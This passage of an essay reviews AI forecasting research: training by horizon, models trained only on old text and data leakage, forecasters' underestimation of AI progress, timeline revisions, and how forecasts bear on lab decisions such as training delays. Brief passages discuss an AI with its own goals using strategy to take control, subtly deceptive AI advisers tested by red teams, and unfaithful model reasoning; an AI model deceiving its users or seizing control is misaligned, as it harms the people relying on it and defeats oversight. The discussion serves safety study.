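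Dai is more hopeful about strategy than about philosophy. In *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* (2026), he proposes that sufficiently competent AI systems might recognise that it is too dangerous for AI to keep improving itself, and help people arrange a pause. He expects strategy to be easier to train than philosophy because the goal is clearer and because large strategic problems resemble smaller ones that provide feedback. One commenter expected strategic competence to improve largely in step with general capability anyway, and neither prediction is based on an experiment.

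### Next week, next year and next decade

Feedback also becomes scarcer as forecasts extend further into the future. Researchers can train a model's forecasting only on events that happened between the end of its data and today. If the data ended a year ago, they can't train it on forecasts of more than a year. In practice the horizons are much shorter. In Ye and colleagues' experiment, the median forecast horizon was about eight days in training and about six in testing.

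Finnveden proposes a different method for each horizon.

| Horizon | Outcomes to learn from | Proposed method | What must carry over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days or weeks | Plentiful | Train directly on outcomes | Very little |
| One month to a year | Some | Try different reasoning strategies and teach the ones that work | The strategies must work on new questions |
| More than a year | None | Have people judge the model's reasoning, using lessons from shorter horizons | What works over months must work over decades |

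The middle method also requires the model to follow the strategy it was told to use. This is hard to confirm, because a forecasting model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what changed its forecast.

The riskiest assumption is that judgment learned on short-range questions will carry over to the longest-range ones. Suppose a government has a 1% chance of falling in any given week. A model that always predicts its survival will be right about next week 99% of the time. Over ten years, or 520 weeks, the chance that the government falls at least once is 1 − 0.99^520, or 99.5%. A model that has learned to turn a weekly rate into a long-run probability would be right about the decade, but one that has only learned from short questions that dramatic events rarely happen would be badly wrong.

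For this reason Finnveden wants lessons that people can read. If experiments over several months show that arguments from analogy work badly, people can consider whether the same is likely to hold over ten years. They can't do this with a 100,000-word prompt that improves forecasts for no reason anyone understands. He also suggests a test in which one team makes an AI adviser as subtly misleading as possible. If people can't detect the deception in forecasts about the next few months, they shouldn't expect to detect it in forecasts about the next decade.

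So far the evidence on long-range transfer concerns consistency. Chandak and colleagues found that their trained model contradicted itself less about events up to 2028, but a forecaster can be consistent and still wrong. Someone who gives an event a 30% chance and its opposite a 70% chance is consistent, even if the event is almost certain.

### Models that know only the past

Researchers could get around the shortage of known outcomes for long-range forecasts by training a model only on old text. A model that has read nothing written after 1930 could make long-range forecasts about the 1940s, and researchers could check them against the historical record. Finnveden imagines models that know nothing of the last 3, 30 or 300 years, which researchers could use to find out what kinds of reasoning work for forecasting over long periods.

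Several groups have started building such models. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes twelve small models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. For *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), Luo, Shinnick and colleagues trained a larger model on 54 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of historical text. They also compiled a test of 2,344 historical events to check what the model has learned and whether that includes anything from after its cutoff.

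Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) ran the nearest thing to a long-range forecasting test in *Introducing talkie*. They trained a model, talkie, on 260 billion tokens of text from before 1931, then measured how improbable nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events were under the model. Improbability was higher for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This is only a rough measure of foresight, because the model may assign a low probability to a sentence about television when the words are unfamiliar, even if it would have given good odds on the event.

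Keeping later information out of the training data is difficult. Old books contain modern introductions and footnotes, archives record the wrong dates, and modern software for reading scanned pages sometimes inserts modern facts. Levine and colleagues found that talkie had learned some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Yet The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* (2026) reports that the model's answers treated a second world war as unlikely and described 2026 as a world of steamships and penny novels. A model can evidently contain leaked facts that don't appear in its answer to an obvious question, so asking it directly is a poor test for leaks. Talkie's developers also used current Claude models to teach it to converse, which could introduce more modern knowledge. Finnveden notes that dating errors are harmful in only one direction.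 Mistaking an old document for a new one loses a little data, but mistaking a new one for an old one may give the model the answers.

Such leaks can make a model look much wiser than it is. In *DatedGPT*, models trained on data from the outcome period predicted stock returns significantly better than those that weren't. Partly because of this problem, Metaculus's researchers distrust claims that AI matches superforecasters when the tests use past questions (*AI forecasting in 2026*). He, Lv and colleagues (2025) treat results from strictly dated models as a cautious lower bound on how much AI can predict, since these models can't have remembered the outcomes and a stronger model might do better (*Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*).

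Models trained on old text are weak, so it is hard to tell from them how much a way of reasoning would help a current model. Talkie, one of these models, did worse than an otherwise identical model trained on the web, and removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 only halved the gap. In April 2026, Levine and colleagues estimated that they could gather enough old text to train a model as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. A way of reasoning that helps a model at that level may do nothing for a current one, as happened with Metaculus's prompts. Artificially generated text could supply more data, but Finnveden advises against working on it because it would be very useful for AI capabilities in general.

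History also provides fewer tests than it seems to. In 1930, the right forecasts about French elections, British food prices and American shipbuilding in 1942 all depended on whether there would be a war. If the errors on any two of n questions have a correlation of ρ, the average score is only as reliable as it would be with

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent questions. With a thousand questions and a correlation of just 0.1, that is about ten. A series of models with different cutoffs would help, though two models dated 1930 and 1931 face much the same future.

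Old-text models do offer a good way to test whether judgment can improve separately. Levine and colleagues want to see whether talkie's successors can arrive at later inventions, such as the helicopter that Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935. Researchers could train such a model to forecast, then measure both its foresight and its inventiveness. If the filtering works, the model can't have read the answers to either test. Talkie is far too weak for this. When it was shown examples of computer programs, its only correct new programs were single lines or small changes to the examples.

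### Is good judgment itself dangerous?

Accurate probabilities are useful to anyone making a choice, whatever their goals, and traders are an obvious example. *DatedGPT* reports that one of its models, forecasting from 61,000 sets of company headlines, achieved a Sharpe ratio of 3.20. This ratio is the average return above that of a safe investment, divided by how much the return fluctuates, and investors usually consider anything above 1 good. In *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026), a model trained on outcomes beat five other systems, although its score fell from 54 to 35 when the researchers included every candidate task instead of a selected set. Finance is interested in such models, even though results on past prices often shrink in real trading.

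A trader with more accurate forecasts makes money at the expense of whoever takes the other side, and can spend it on improving those forecasts. Forethought worries about a similar cycle in politics, in which whoever has the best tools keeps getting further ahead. In military planning, an accurate forecast might prevent an attack if it predicts that an ally will intervene, or encourage one if it predicts that nobody will. Finnveden therefore wants AI companies, governments and opposition parties to get powerful forecasting tools at about the same time, so that each can check the others.

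The most serious case is an AI system with goals of its own. Dai acknowledges that his proposal could backfire if such a system used better strategy to take control. In response, Finnveden suggests also trying to increase how much of a system's knowledge developers can use for their purposes, relative to how much the system can use for its own. Training on outcomes alone may not achieve this. In his example, an AI trained to predict the stock market might develop powerful ideas about how the world works while its developers saw only prices.

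Gooen thinks the danger depends on how good the judgment is. In his view, an AI adviser twice as good as the best human thinkers, and more honest, would leave people better off, because they already defer to experts with serious flaws. Such an adviser might be excellent at choosing research priorities and still unable to carry out the research. A system a hundred times as good could be dangerous, so he would start with the weaker one and ask it how to proceed. This is reasonable if people can tell that the first adviser is trustworthy. If they are wrong about that, following its advice on the next step could be dangerous.

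Because judgment is useful in planning, it is also harder to defend the strong reading of "separately", in which an intervention improves judgment and no other ability. Suppose a system must repeatedly choose between two research projects, one with a 60% chance of success and the other with a 20% chance. If it picks at random, it succeeds 40% of the time, but if it learns to recognise the better project, it succeeds 60% of the time. Its research output rises by half, although it is no better at coding, mathematics or running experiments. A benchmark of separate technical problems would not detect the change, because the system doesn't choose which problems to work on.

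The strong reading is therefore probably unattainable for a system that acts on its own forecasts, except for judgment about matters that don't affect its work. It can still hold if a statistician corrects the finished forecasts and shows the corrections only to the people who asked for them, since the system's own plans stay the same. The middle reading is much easier to defend, because a system that chooses its projects better still can't complete one that exceeds its technical skill, while a government that asks it for forecasts gets the full benefit of its better judgment.

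## How well forecasters have predicted AI progress

Most research on forecasting skill has used questions about elections, wars and economic figures. A government deciding whether to allow the release of a powerful AI system needs forecasts about AI itself, where few past cases exist to supply a base rate and progress can suddenly speed up. So far, people who forecast politics well have predicted AI progress less accurately than specialists, and both groups have underestimated its speed.

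### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The most direct comparison comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts in fields that bear on human extinction, such as AI and pandemics. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they went through four stages of deliberation, with incentives to forecast accurately and to write arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

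By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. A sample of the educated public did far worse, scoring about as well as a participant at the 3rd percentile.

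Individual participants, though, did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. These rules were hard to beat on many of the questions, which concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or figures that moved slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median did not clearly beat the rule that extended the trend.

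AI progress badly surprised both groups. The table shows the probabilities they had given to the actual results on three language-model benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
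| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold level at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better on all four, but their forecasts about climate technology were worse. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, the experts by more. Because the experts expected faster progress in both fields, their lead on AI may owe as much to optimism about technology as to knowledge of AI, although the AI and climate experts were presumably different people.

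Superforecasters tend to start from a base rate and expect little change. That usually works for questions such as whether a government will fall, but it works badly when a technology is improving faster than it used to. They also could not update their tournament forecasts after 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Frequent updating is one of their strengths, and in the Good Judgment Project it had predicted accuracy better than any test of ability.

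### What a few surprises can show

One surprise proves little. If a forecaster's 2.3% forecasts are well calibrated, about one in 43 of those events will happen.

Four surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence than one, but how much stronger depends on whether they had a common cause. If the four AI outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of 0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023, or about 1 in 32,000, that all four would happen, and the experts' would imply about 1 in 500. But the outcomes were not independent, because one advance in language models can raise scores on every test. However they are connected, all four together can't be more likely than the least likely one, so the chance is at most 2.3% on the superforecasters' figures and 8.6% on the experts'. This is good evidence that the superforecasters were too sceptical about these tests,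 but rather weak evidence that the experts were.

Other forecasters made the same mistake on other questions, which makes bad luck a less likely explanation. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, commissioned forecasts of AI progress from Metaculus. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 of 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. Metaculus's users had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers, so their error was narrower than a general scepticism about AI.

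Prieto also found that their forecasts about AI were less informative than usual. They averaged a logarithmic score of 0.70 on AI questions, compared with 2.17 on all of Metaculus's questions with numerical answers. A score of zero is no better than spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers. The gap is only a rough guide to how much harder the AI questions were, because the score also depends on how wide a range each question allows.

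The pattern continued in 2025 and 2026, even though forecasters had seen several years of rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Todd, who is on the panel, compared its forecasts and some others with what happened.

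| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd, higher than most: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
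| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | Median AI researcher in late 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

The median expert in a Forecasting Research Institute survey expected the best AI system to score 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems, by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed.

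Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. His own forecasts also underestimated progress, partly because he couldn't tell in early 2025 whether a recent speed-up would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. That was a reasonable way to handle the uncertainty. But he also treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as a small step, even though the score had doubled. When scores grow by a constant factor, the same growth would take a score from 10% to 20%, not 12%.

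Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effects on employment or economic output by now, and famous predictions have often overestimated progress. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous website, had settled five of these famous predictions by September. Only the prediction of an Olympiad gold medal came true. The four failures included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site deliberately picks the loudest predictions, so its 20% success rate is weak evidence about forecasters in general, but it shows that habitually predicting faster progress isn't enough to make someone accurate.

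### Predicting when AI would match top forecasters

Forecasters have also predicted when AI would catch up with them. Bastani and colleagues compared their trend line with the opinions of Nate Silver, a statistician known for election forecasts, and the economist Tyler Cowen. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel later predicted dates, and Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, extended Metaculus's trend line.

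| Forecaster | Made or published | Predicted date |
|---|---|---|
| Nate Silver | 2025 | 10 to 15 years later |
| Tyler Cowen | 2025 | 1 to 2 years later |
| Institute's trend line | October 2025 | November 2026 (95% interval: December 2025 to January 2028) |
| Panel, median superforecaster | February 2026 | 2028 |
| Panel, median expert | February 2026 | 2030 |
| Panel, median member of the public | February 2026 | 2033 |
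| Alexander, from Metaculus's trend line | July 2026 | About January 2027 |

Alexander put the best bots at about 31 points and Metaculus's professionals at 36. If the bots gained 0.9 points a month, they would catch up in about six months.

By December 2026 the best AI systems were roughly level with top human forecasters on both ForecastBench and Metaculus, so Cowen's prediction and the two trend lines were close, while Silver's estimate looks far too late. The Forecasting Research Institute's separate trend lines for the two kinds of ForecastBench question were also fairly accurate. They pointed to June 2026 for questions generated from datasets, and the institute reports that AI systems matched the superforecasters on those in May. For questions taken from prediction markets they pointed to March 2026, and the institute reports that one system ranked above the superforecasters by July.

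The panel predicted when AI would beat the superforecasters' score, which is harder than matching it, so 2028 could still be about right.

The superforecasters on the panel expected AI to improve faster than the experts did, whereas in 2022 they had expected slower progress than the experts. They may have understood this test better. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* shows that several of them gave an early date while arguing that the milestone would mean little. One forecaster pointed out that if the institute evaluates enough systems, a system will eventually pass by luck. For example, if 20 slightly inferior systems each have an independent 5% chance of a lucky pass, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

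A trend can also end suddenly if progress reaches a limit. Alexander mentions a prediction by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because so much of what happens is unpredictable. Their prediction has held so far, since AI has caught up with the best people without clearly passing them. If AI forecasters keep improving at the same rate, the prediction will prove wrong within a year or two.

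### When forecasters change their minds

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts the arrival of very powerful AI, has revised its dates several times. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. They considered that the most likely year, but the dates by which they gave it a 50% chance were later. They then pushed those dates further into the future. According to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since*, one team member's 50% date for AI that outperforms top experts moved from 2031 in April 2025 to 2035 in November.

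Events gave the retreat some support. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress in 2025 had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. They later raised this estimate to about 75%.

In 2026 the forecast dates moved earlier again. In the spring, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the date by which Daniel Kokotajlo gave even odds of fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead barely changed their dates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and said they felt "somewhat more confident".

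Less than three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They define this as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Before this update, Kokotajlo had expected it soonest, and he had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

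Their main reason was a report from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, and that roughly 80% of the acceleration came from AI. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

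Croxton (2026) reports in *'I was seriously wrong'* that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as early as 2027.

#### Was the earlier judgment poor?

Good judgment sometimes requires a very large revision. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that AI research is about to accelerate sharply. She thinks a report like METR's has a 30% chance of appearing if it is and a 3% chance if it isn't. Once the report appears, her probability should be

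0.2 × 0.3 / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.03) = 71%

If she moved only to 35%, she would be underreacting.

A revision does show poor judgment if the forecaster could have predicted it. Suppose she sees a 60% chance that METR will confirm the acceleration, which would raise her estimate to 80%, and a 40% chance that it will publish something that would lower her estimate to 10%. Then her estimate before the report should already be 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 10% = 52%. If it is still 20%, she has not accounted for what she expects the report to say.

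Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* that people should have made a large part of their November revisions months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were moving. This criticism is fair to anyone who believed the companies. People who had discounted the companies' statements as advertising had a better excuse, because confirmation from an outside evaluator gave them new information.

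One surprise at the 4% level does not by itself show that the AI Futures Project forecasts badly, since a well-calibrated group that tests its model against one new figure every quarter should see one about every six years. It is a worse sign that the group grew more confident just before its model failed. Its improved methods had apparently not made the model more reliable at predicting the next few months.

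The group may also have overreacted in November. Several of its new extrapolations depend on recent data from one company, Anthropic, and METR said it would not be surprised if Anthropic's true rate of progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Mowshowitz thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not, and worries that some people now treat it as the expected outcome.

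A forecaster who keeps revising in the same direction is probably adjusting too slowly. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), a METR researcher found that forecasts for 2026 made in mid-January already seemed much too conservative a month later. The AI Futures Project's three revisions in 2026 all moved its dates earlier. But if each revision had been equally likely to go either way, all three would still go in the same direction a quarter of the time, and the project's revisions in 2025 had mostly moved its dates later. This record is too short to tell slow adjustment from bad luck.

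### AI forecasts about AI

AI systems might avoid these mistakes or repeat them. They were trained on text by people who underestimated AI, and much of their training text about AI describes older models. The published summaries of ForecastBench and Metaculus's bot tournaments give scores by question type but none specifically for questions about AI, so they don't show whether the bots' skill extends to that subject. Researchers could test this by giving the bots the panel's questions about benchmarks and revenue, then comparing their scores with those of the panel and a simple trend line.

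Some organisations are using AI systems to forecast the dangers of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a regularly updated set of forecasts from four leading models. In September, the models' median probability of an AI-caused catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity was 0.47% by the end of 2030 and 6% by the end of 2050. Individual models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. Human experts answering a similar question a few months earlier gave 0.3% and 2%.

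It is hard to say whether the models or the experts deserve more trust. Good scores on short-range questions don't show which to trust, because in the 2022 tournament a person's accuracy on the 38 questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-term risk. The models have made at least one forecast about AI that can be checked soon. Their median prediction was that the best model would score 176 on the Epoch Capabilities Index on 10 March 2027.

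#### A treaty to slow AI

Alexander asked two commercial forecasting systems how likely the United States and China were to agree on a treaty to slow AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on what data centres are doing. FutureSearch's system gave 1% and Preseen's gave 2.2%.

The agreement between them is weak evidence that they are right, because systems like these are usually built around a leading model and may make the same mistakes. Alexander had also asked them whether the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040. They gave probabilities of 7% and 8.8%, while a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. Again, nobody yet knows whether these forecasts are accurate.

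Alexander rejected the forecasts about the treaty for two reasons. He argued that AI forecasters have not proved themselves on events this unusual, and that AI experts, including people worried about AI's dangers, have predicted the course of AI better than superforecasters have. He admitted that rejecting them looked bad, because his own movement had put a great deal of money and energy into getting such a treaty, and this was the first time the systems' advice had seriously challenged his views.

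The 2022 tournament only partly supports his second reason. The experts did better at predicting what AI would be able to do, but a treaty depends on what two governments will accept, which is much closer to the questions superforecasters usually answer. Rival powers rarely make binding agreements to restrain a valuable technology, so a low estimate is a sensible starting point.

Still, if the systems' forecasts underestimate how fast AI will improve, they will also underestimate how soon it might alarm both governments enough to negotiate. Alexander could test for this by asking each system to redo its treaty forecast on the assumption that AI takes over most AI research in 2027. If the probability rose sharply, his disagreement with the systems would be largely about the speed of AI progress, which forecasters have tended to underestimate. If it stayed near 1%, the disagreement would be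 about how governments behave, and he would have less reason to trust his own view over the systems' forecasts.

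## Whether better forecasts would improve decisions about AI

A forecast improves a decision only if it changes what somebody does. In an invented example, a laboratory is about to train a new AI system and could delay the run to look for flaws. The delay would mean a loss of 8 units, and would prevent a failure that has a 10% chance of happening and would mean a loss of 100. Going ahead has an expected loss of 0.10 × 100 = 10, which is more than 8, so the laboratory delays.

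The laboratory faces the same choice before every run, and a forecasting service offers to estimate each run's risk separately. Delaying has the lower expected loss whenever the risk is above 8 / 100 = 8%. The table compares five possible services, all perfectly calibrated and each with forecasts that average 10%.

| Forecasts | Brier score | What the laboratory does | Average cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
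| 10% for every run | 0.0900 | Always delays | 8.0 |
| 9% for four runs in five, 14% for the fifth | 0.0896 | Always delays | 8.0 |
| 7% for four runs in five, 22% for the fifth | 0.0864 | Delays one run in five | 7.2 |
| 2% for four runs in five, 42% for the fifth | 0.0644 | Delays one run in five | 3.2 |
| 0% or 100%, and always right | 0 | Delays one run in ten | 0.8 |

The second service is more accurate than the first but worth nothing to this laboratory, because 9% and 14% are both above 8%. The fourth cuts the average cost from 8 to 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 8 = 3.2.

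All of that saving comes from starting four runs in five on time, so in this case better forecasts make the laboratory less cautious. If a delay cost 12, the laboratory would normally go ahead, and the same forecasts would lead it to delay one run in five, cutting the average cost from 10 to 4. People who want AI development to slow down can't assume that better forecasts will slow it.

Sharp forecasts can also let people agree on a decision even if they disagree about how bad a failure would be. At a risk of 10%, the delay is worthwhile only to people who think a failure would cost more than 80. At 42%, everyone who puts the cost above about 19 would delay, and at 2%, everyone who puts it below 400 would go ahead.

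### How long to wait

Anthropic made a decision of this kind in November 2026, when it postponed pretraining, the first stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks to improve the model's security and alignment. Chief executive Dario Amodei called the delay "very substantial in a race" where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

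*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also proposes a law with "speed limits" on AI that improves AI. After training a new frontier model, a company would have to wait before using it to make later models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, though Anthropic is starting with 14.

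The probability of a failure isn't enough to choose between 14 days and 90. A delay is worthwhile when

risk of failure × share of failures the delay prevents × cost of a failure > cost of the delay

The invented example assumed that the delay prevented every failure. If it prevented only half of them, the laboratory should delay only when the risk is above 16%, so at 10% it should go ahead. Amodei argued in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that slowing down would give work on preventing risks time to keep up. To choose how long to wait, the laboratory would need a forecast of how much that work would lower the risk by each date.

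A fixed wait makes no use of forecasts about individual models, which is wasteful if the forecasts are good, but it is harder to game. If a low probability could shorten the wait, a company would have a reason to keep trying advisers until one gave it a low probability. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the law would also make companies assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using it internally. A forecast would fit naturally into that assessment, and regulators could prevent gaming by letting a high forecast lengthen the minimum wait but never letting a low one shorten it.

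### Forecasting with an AI assistant

Somebody at the laboratory still has to decide how much to trust an AI system's forecast. An early experiment, *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024), tested whether talking to an AI assistant makes people's forecasts more accurate. In November 2023, 991 people predicted six quantities for the end of the year, such as the number of migrants reaching Europe across the Mediterranean and the computing power of the Bitcoin network.

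Some participants could consult GPT-4 Turbo, one of the best models at the time, with instructions to reason like a superforecaster. Others had the same model with instructions to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group had a much weaker model that did not make forecasts. The errors below are in standard deviations of the control group's errors, and lower is better.

| Assistant | Average error | Average error without the Bitcoin question |
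|---|---|---|
| Weak model, no forecasts | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, superforecaster instructions | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, biased instructions | 0.64 | 0.47 |

Both versions of GPT-4 Turbo helped, with no significant difference between them over all six questions. That is odd, because the biased version gave very inaccurate answers when the researchers asked it directly. It overestimated the number of migrants by 471%, while the other version overestimated it by 20%.

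Perhaps even a poor assistant helps people who have no idea whether a figure is in the thousands or the millions. If so, the benefit may not carry over to estimating the chance that a training run fails, since everyone already knows a probability lies between 0% and 100%. The experiment also doesn't measure how much an assistant helps compared with having no AI, because the control group had an assistant too. It included only six questions, and one of them was enough to change which assistant looked better.

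A newer pilot study, *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026), used yes-or-no questions and more recent models. Teams of three people forecast events on Polymarket, a prediction market, between November 2025 and January 2026, and each member gave their own probability. Ming later sorted the people who had access to AI by how they had used it.

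| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 35 people without AI | 0.147 |
| 24 people who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 0.104 |
| 9 people who used the AI to check their own guess | 0.317 |
| 9 people who reasoned back and forth with the AI | 0.038 |
| AI alone, average of four models | 0.055 |
| Market price | 0.035 |

Ming concludes that AI helps people with the right traits, such as curiosity and intellectual humility. The scores of the two groups of nine are striking, but Ming formed the groups after seeing how people worked, and people who reason carefully with an AI may already have been better forecasters. They could also have matched the market by looking up its price.

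A safer comparison is between everyone who had AI and everyone who did not. The 42 people with AI averaged a score of 0.136, barely better than the 0.147 of those without it and much worse than the AI's own 0.055. On these questions, most people would have scored better by submitting the AI's forecast unchanged. This doesn't mean they should let the AI make the decision, since they may know much more than it does about how badly a delay or a failure would affect them.

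#### Learning whom to trust

To use a forecast well, people need to learn how reliable its source is. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, studied this with difficult questions about physics, logic and probability, each with two possible answers. Participants answered on their own, then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant and could change their answers. The assistant always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others.

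When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the reliable assistant persuaded them 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%. So people failed to identify the more reliable assistant from the conversation alone.

The tasks were reasoning puzzles rather than forecasts, and the first experiment used students, who might be easier to persuade than a company's safety staff. But an AI company also gets no quick feedback on long-range forecasts, and an adviser's manner in conversation is apparently a poor substitute for that feedback.

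### Why few institutions use forecasters

The best human forecasters have been available for over a decade, and their record of being consulted should caution anyone who expects AI forecasts to change policy. IARPA funded the tournament that identified superforecasters, and later a Hybrid Forecasting Competition that combined people with machines. Schoenegger and colleagues describe one system from that competition, SAGE, which used statistical models that predate today's chatbots and beat forecasts from people alone. But the success of these research programmes doesn't show that officials used the forecasts to make decisions.

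Companies and charities have consulted forecasters on particular questions. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that Google DeepMind used superforecasters to predict the risks of one of its models, and that hedge funds such as Bridgewater try to hire superforecasters. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, ran a randomised trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters and 47 experts on biosecurity and virology to predict the results. They also asked how the results changed the respondents' views on biological risk, which is closer to what a government needs to know.

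Alexander says that only a few institutions use superforecasters, and only for a few very important questions, which he blames on the trouble and expense. Consulting a team can take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars, while an AI forecast cost him $8 and took five minutes. That difference will matter to a journalist or a small charity, but it can't explain why an AI company doesn't consult forecasters, since tens of thousands of dollars is trivial compared with the cost of delaying a model by six weeks.

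In his Forethought essay, Finnveden offers an explanation that fits the large institutions better, though he calls it a guess. He suggests that habits such as keeping score of one's predictions are useful, but not useful enough for an outsider to easily outcompete an experienced professional who lacks them. Professionals therefore feel little pressure to change, and professional cultures change slowly anyway. If he is right, forecasting should spread fastest where bad predictions quickly cost money, which fits the hedge funds' interest. It should spread more slowly in government departments, because they have no rivals that could put them out of business.

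He expects AI forecasters to gain acceptance more easily. People already measure AI systems with numbers, so nobody has to overcome a profession's reluctance to measure its accuracy. AI's advantage over human experts should also eventually be too large to ignore. He would still improve the tools elsewhere before offering them to governments, where he expects more resistance. He also wants teams working on forecasting inside AI companies, because outside projects may not have access to the strongest models.

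Another obstacle is that a forecast may be unwelcome. Finnveden points out that people are more willing to support a new method while they still expect it to agree with them. Alexander, for example, rejected two AI systems' low forecasts for a treaty his own movement wanted. To guard against this, the laboratory in the invented example could commit in writing, before it sees any forecast, to delay every run with a risk above 8%. Its managers could still break the rule, but they would have to explain why.

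### Advisers that warn against an intelligence explosion

Some people hope AI advisers will do much more than provide better forecasts for individual decisions. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems would build more capable successors, which would build still more capable ones, faster than people could check them. If this is likely to go badly, an adviser with sound judgment should recognise the danger and advise against it. Leaders with good reason to trust the adviser could then agree to hold back. Wei Dai's hope that competent AI systems would help people arrange a pause is a version of this argument.

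The argument depends on the danger being large and on an honest adviser finding it so. The four leading models' median forecast is a 0.47% chance that an AI catastrophe will kill at least a tenth of humanity, roughly 800 million people, by the end of 2030. That implies an expected loss of nearly 4 million lives, but many leaders would find a 0.47% chance reassuring. An adviser that gave them the probability without explaining this would be advising them poorly, even if it forecast well.

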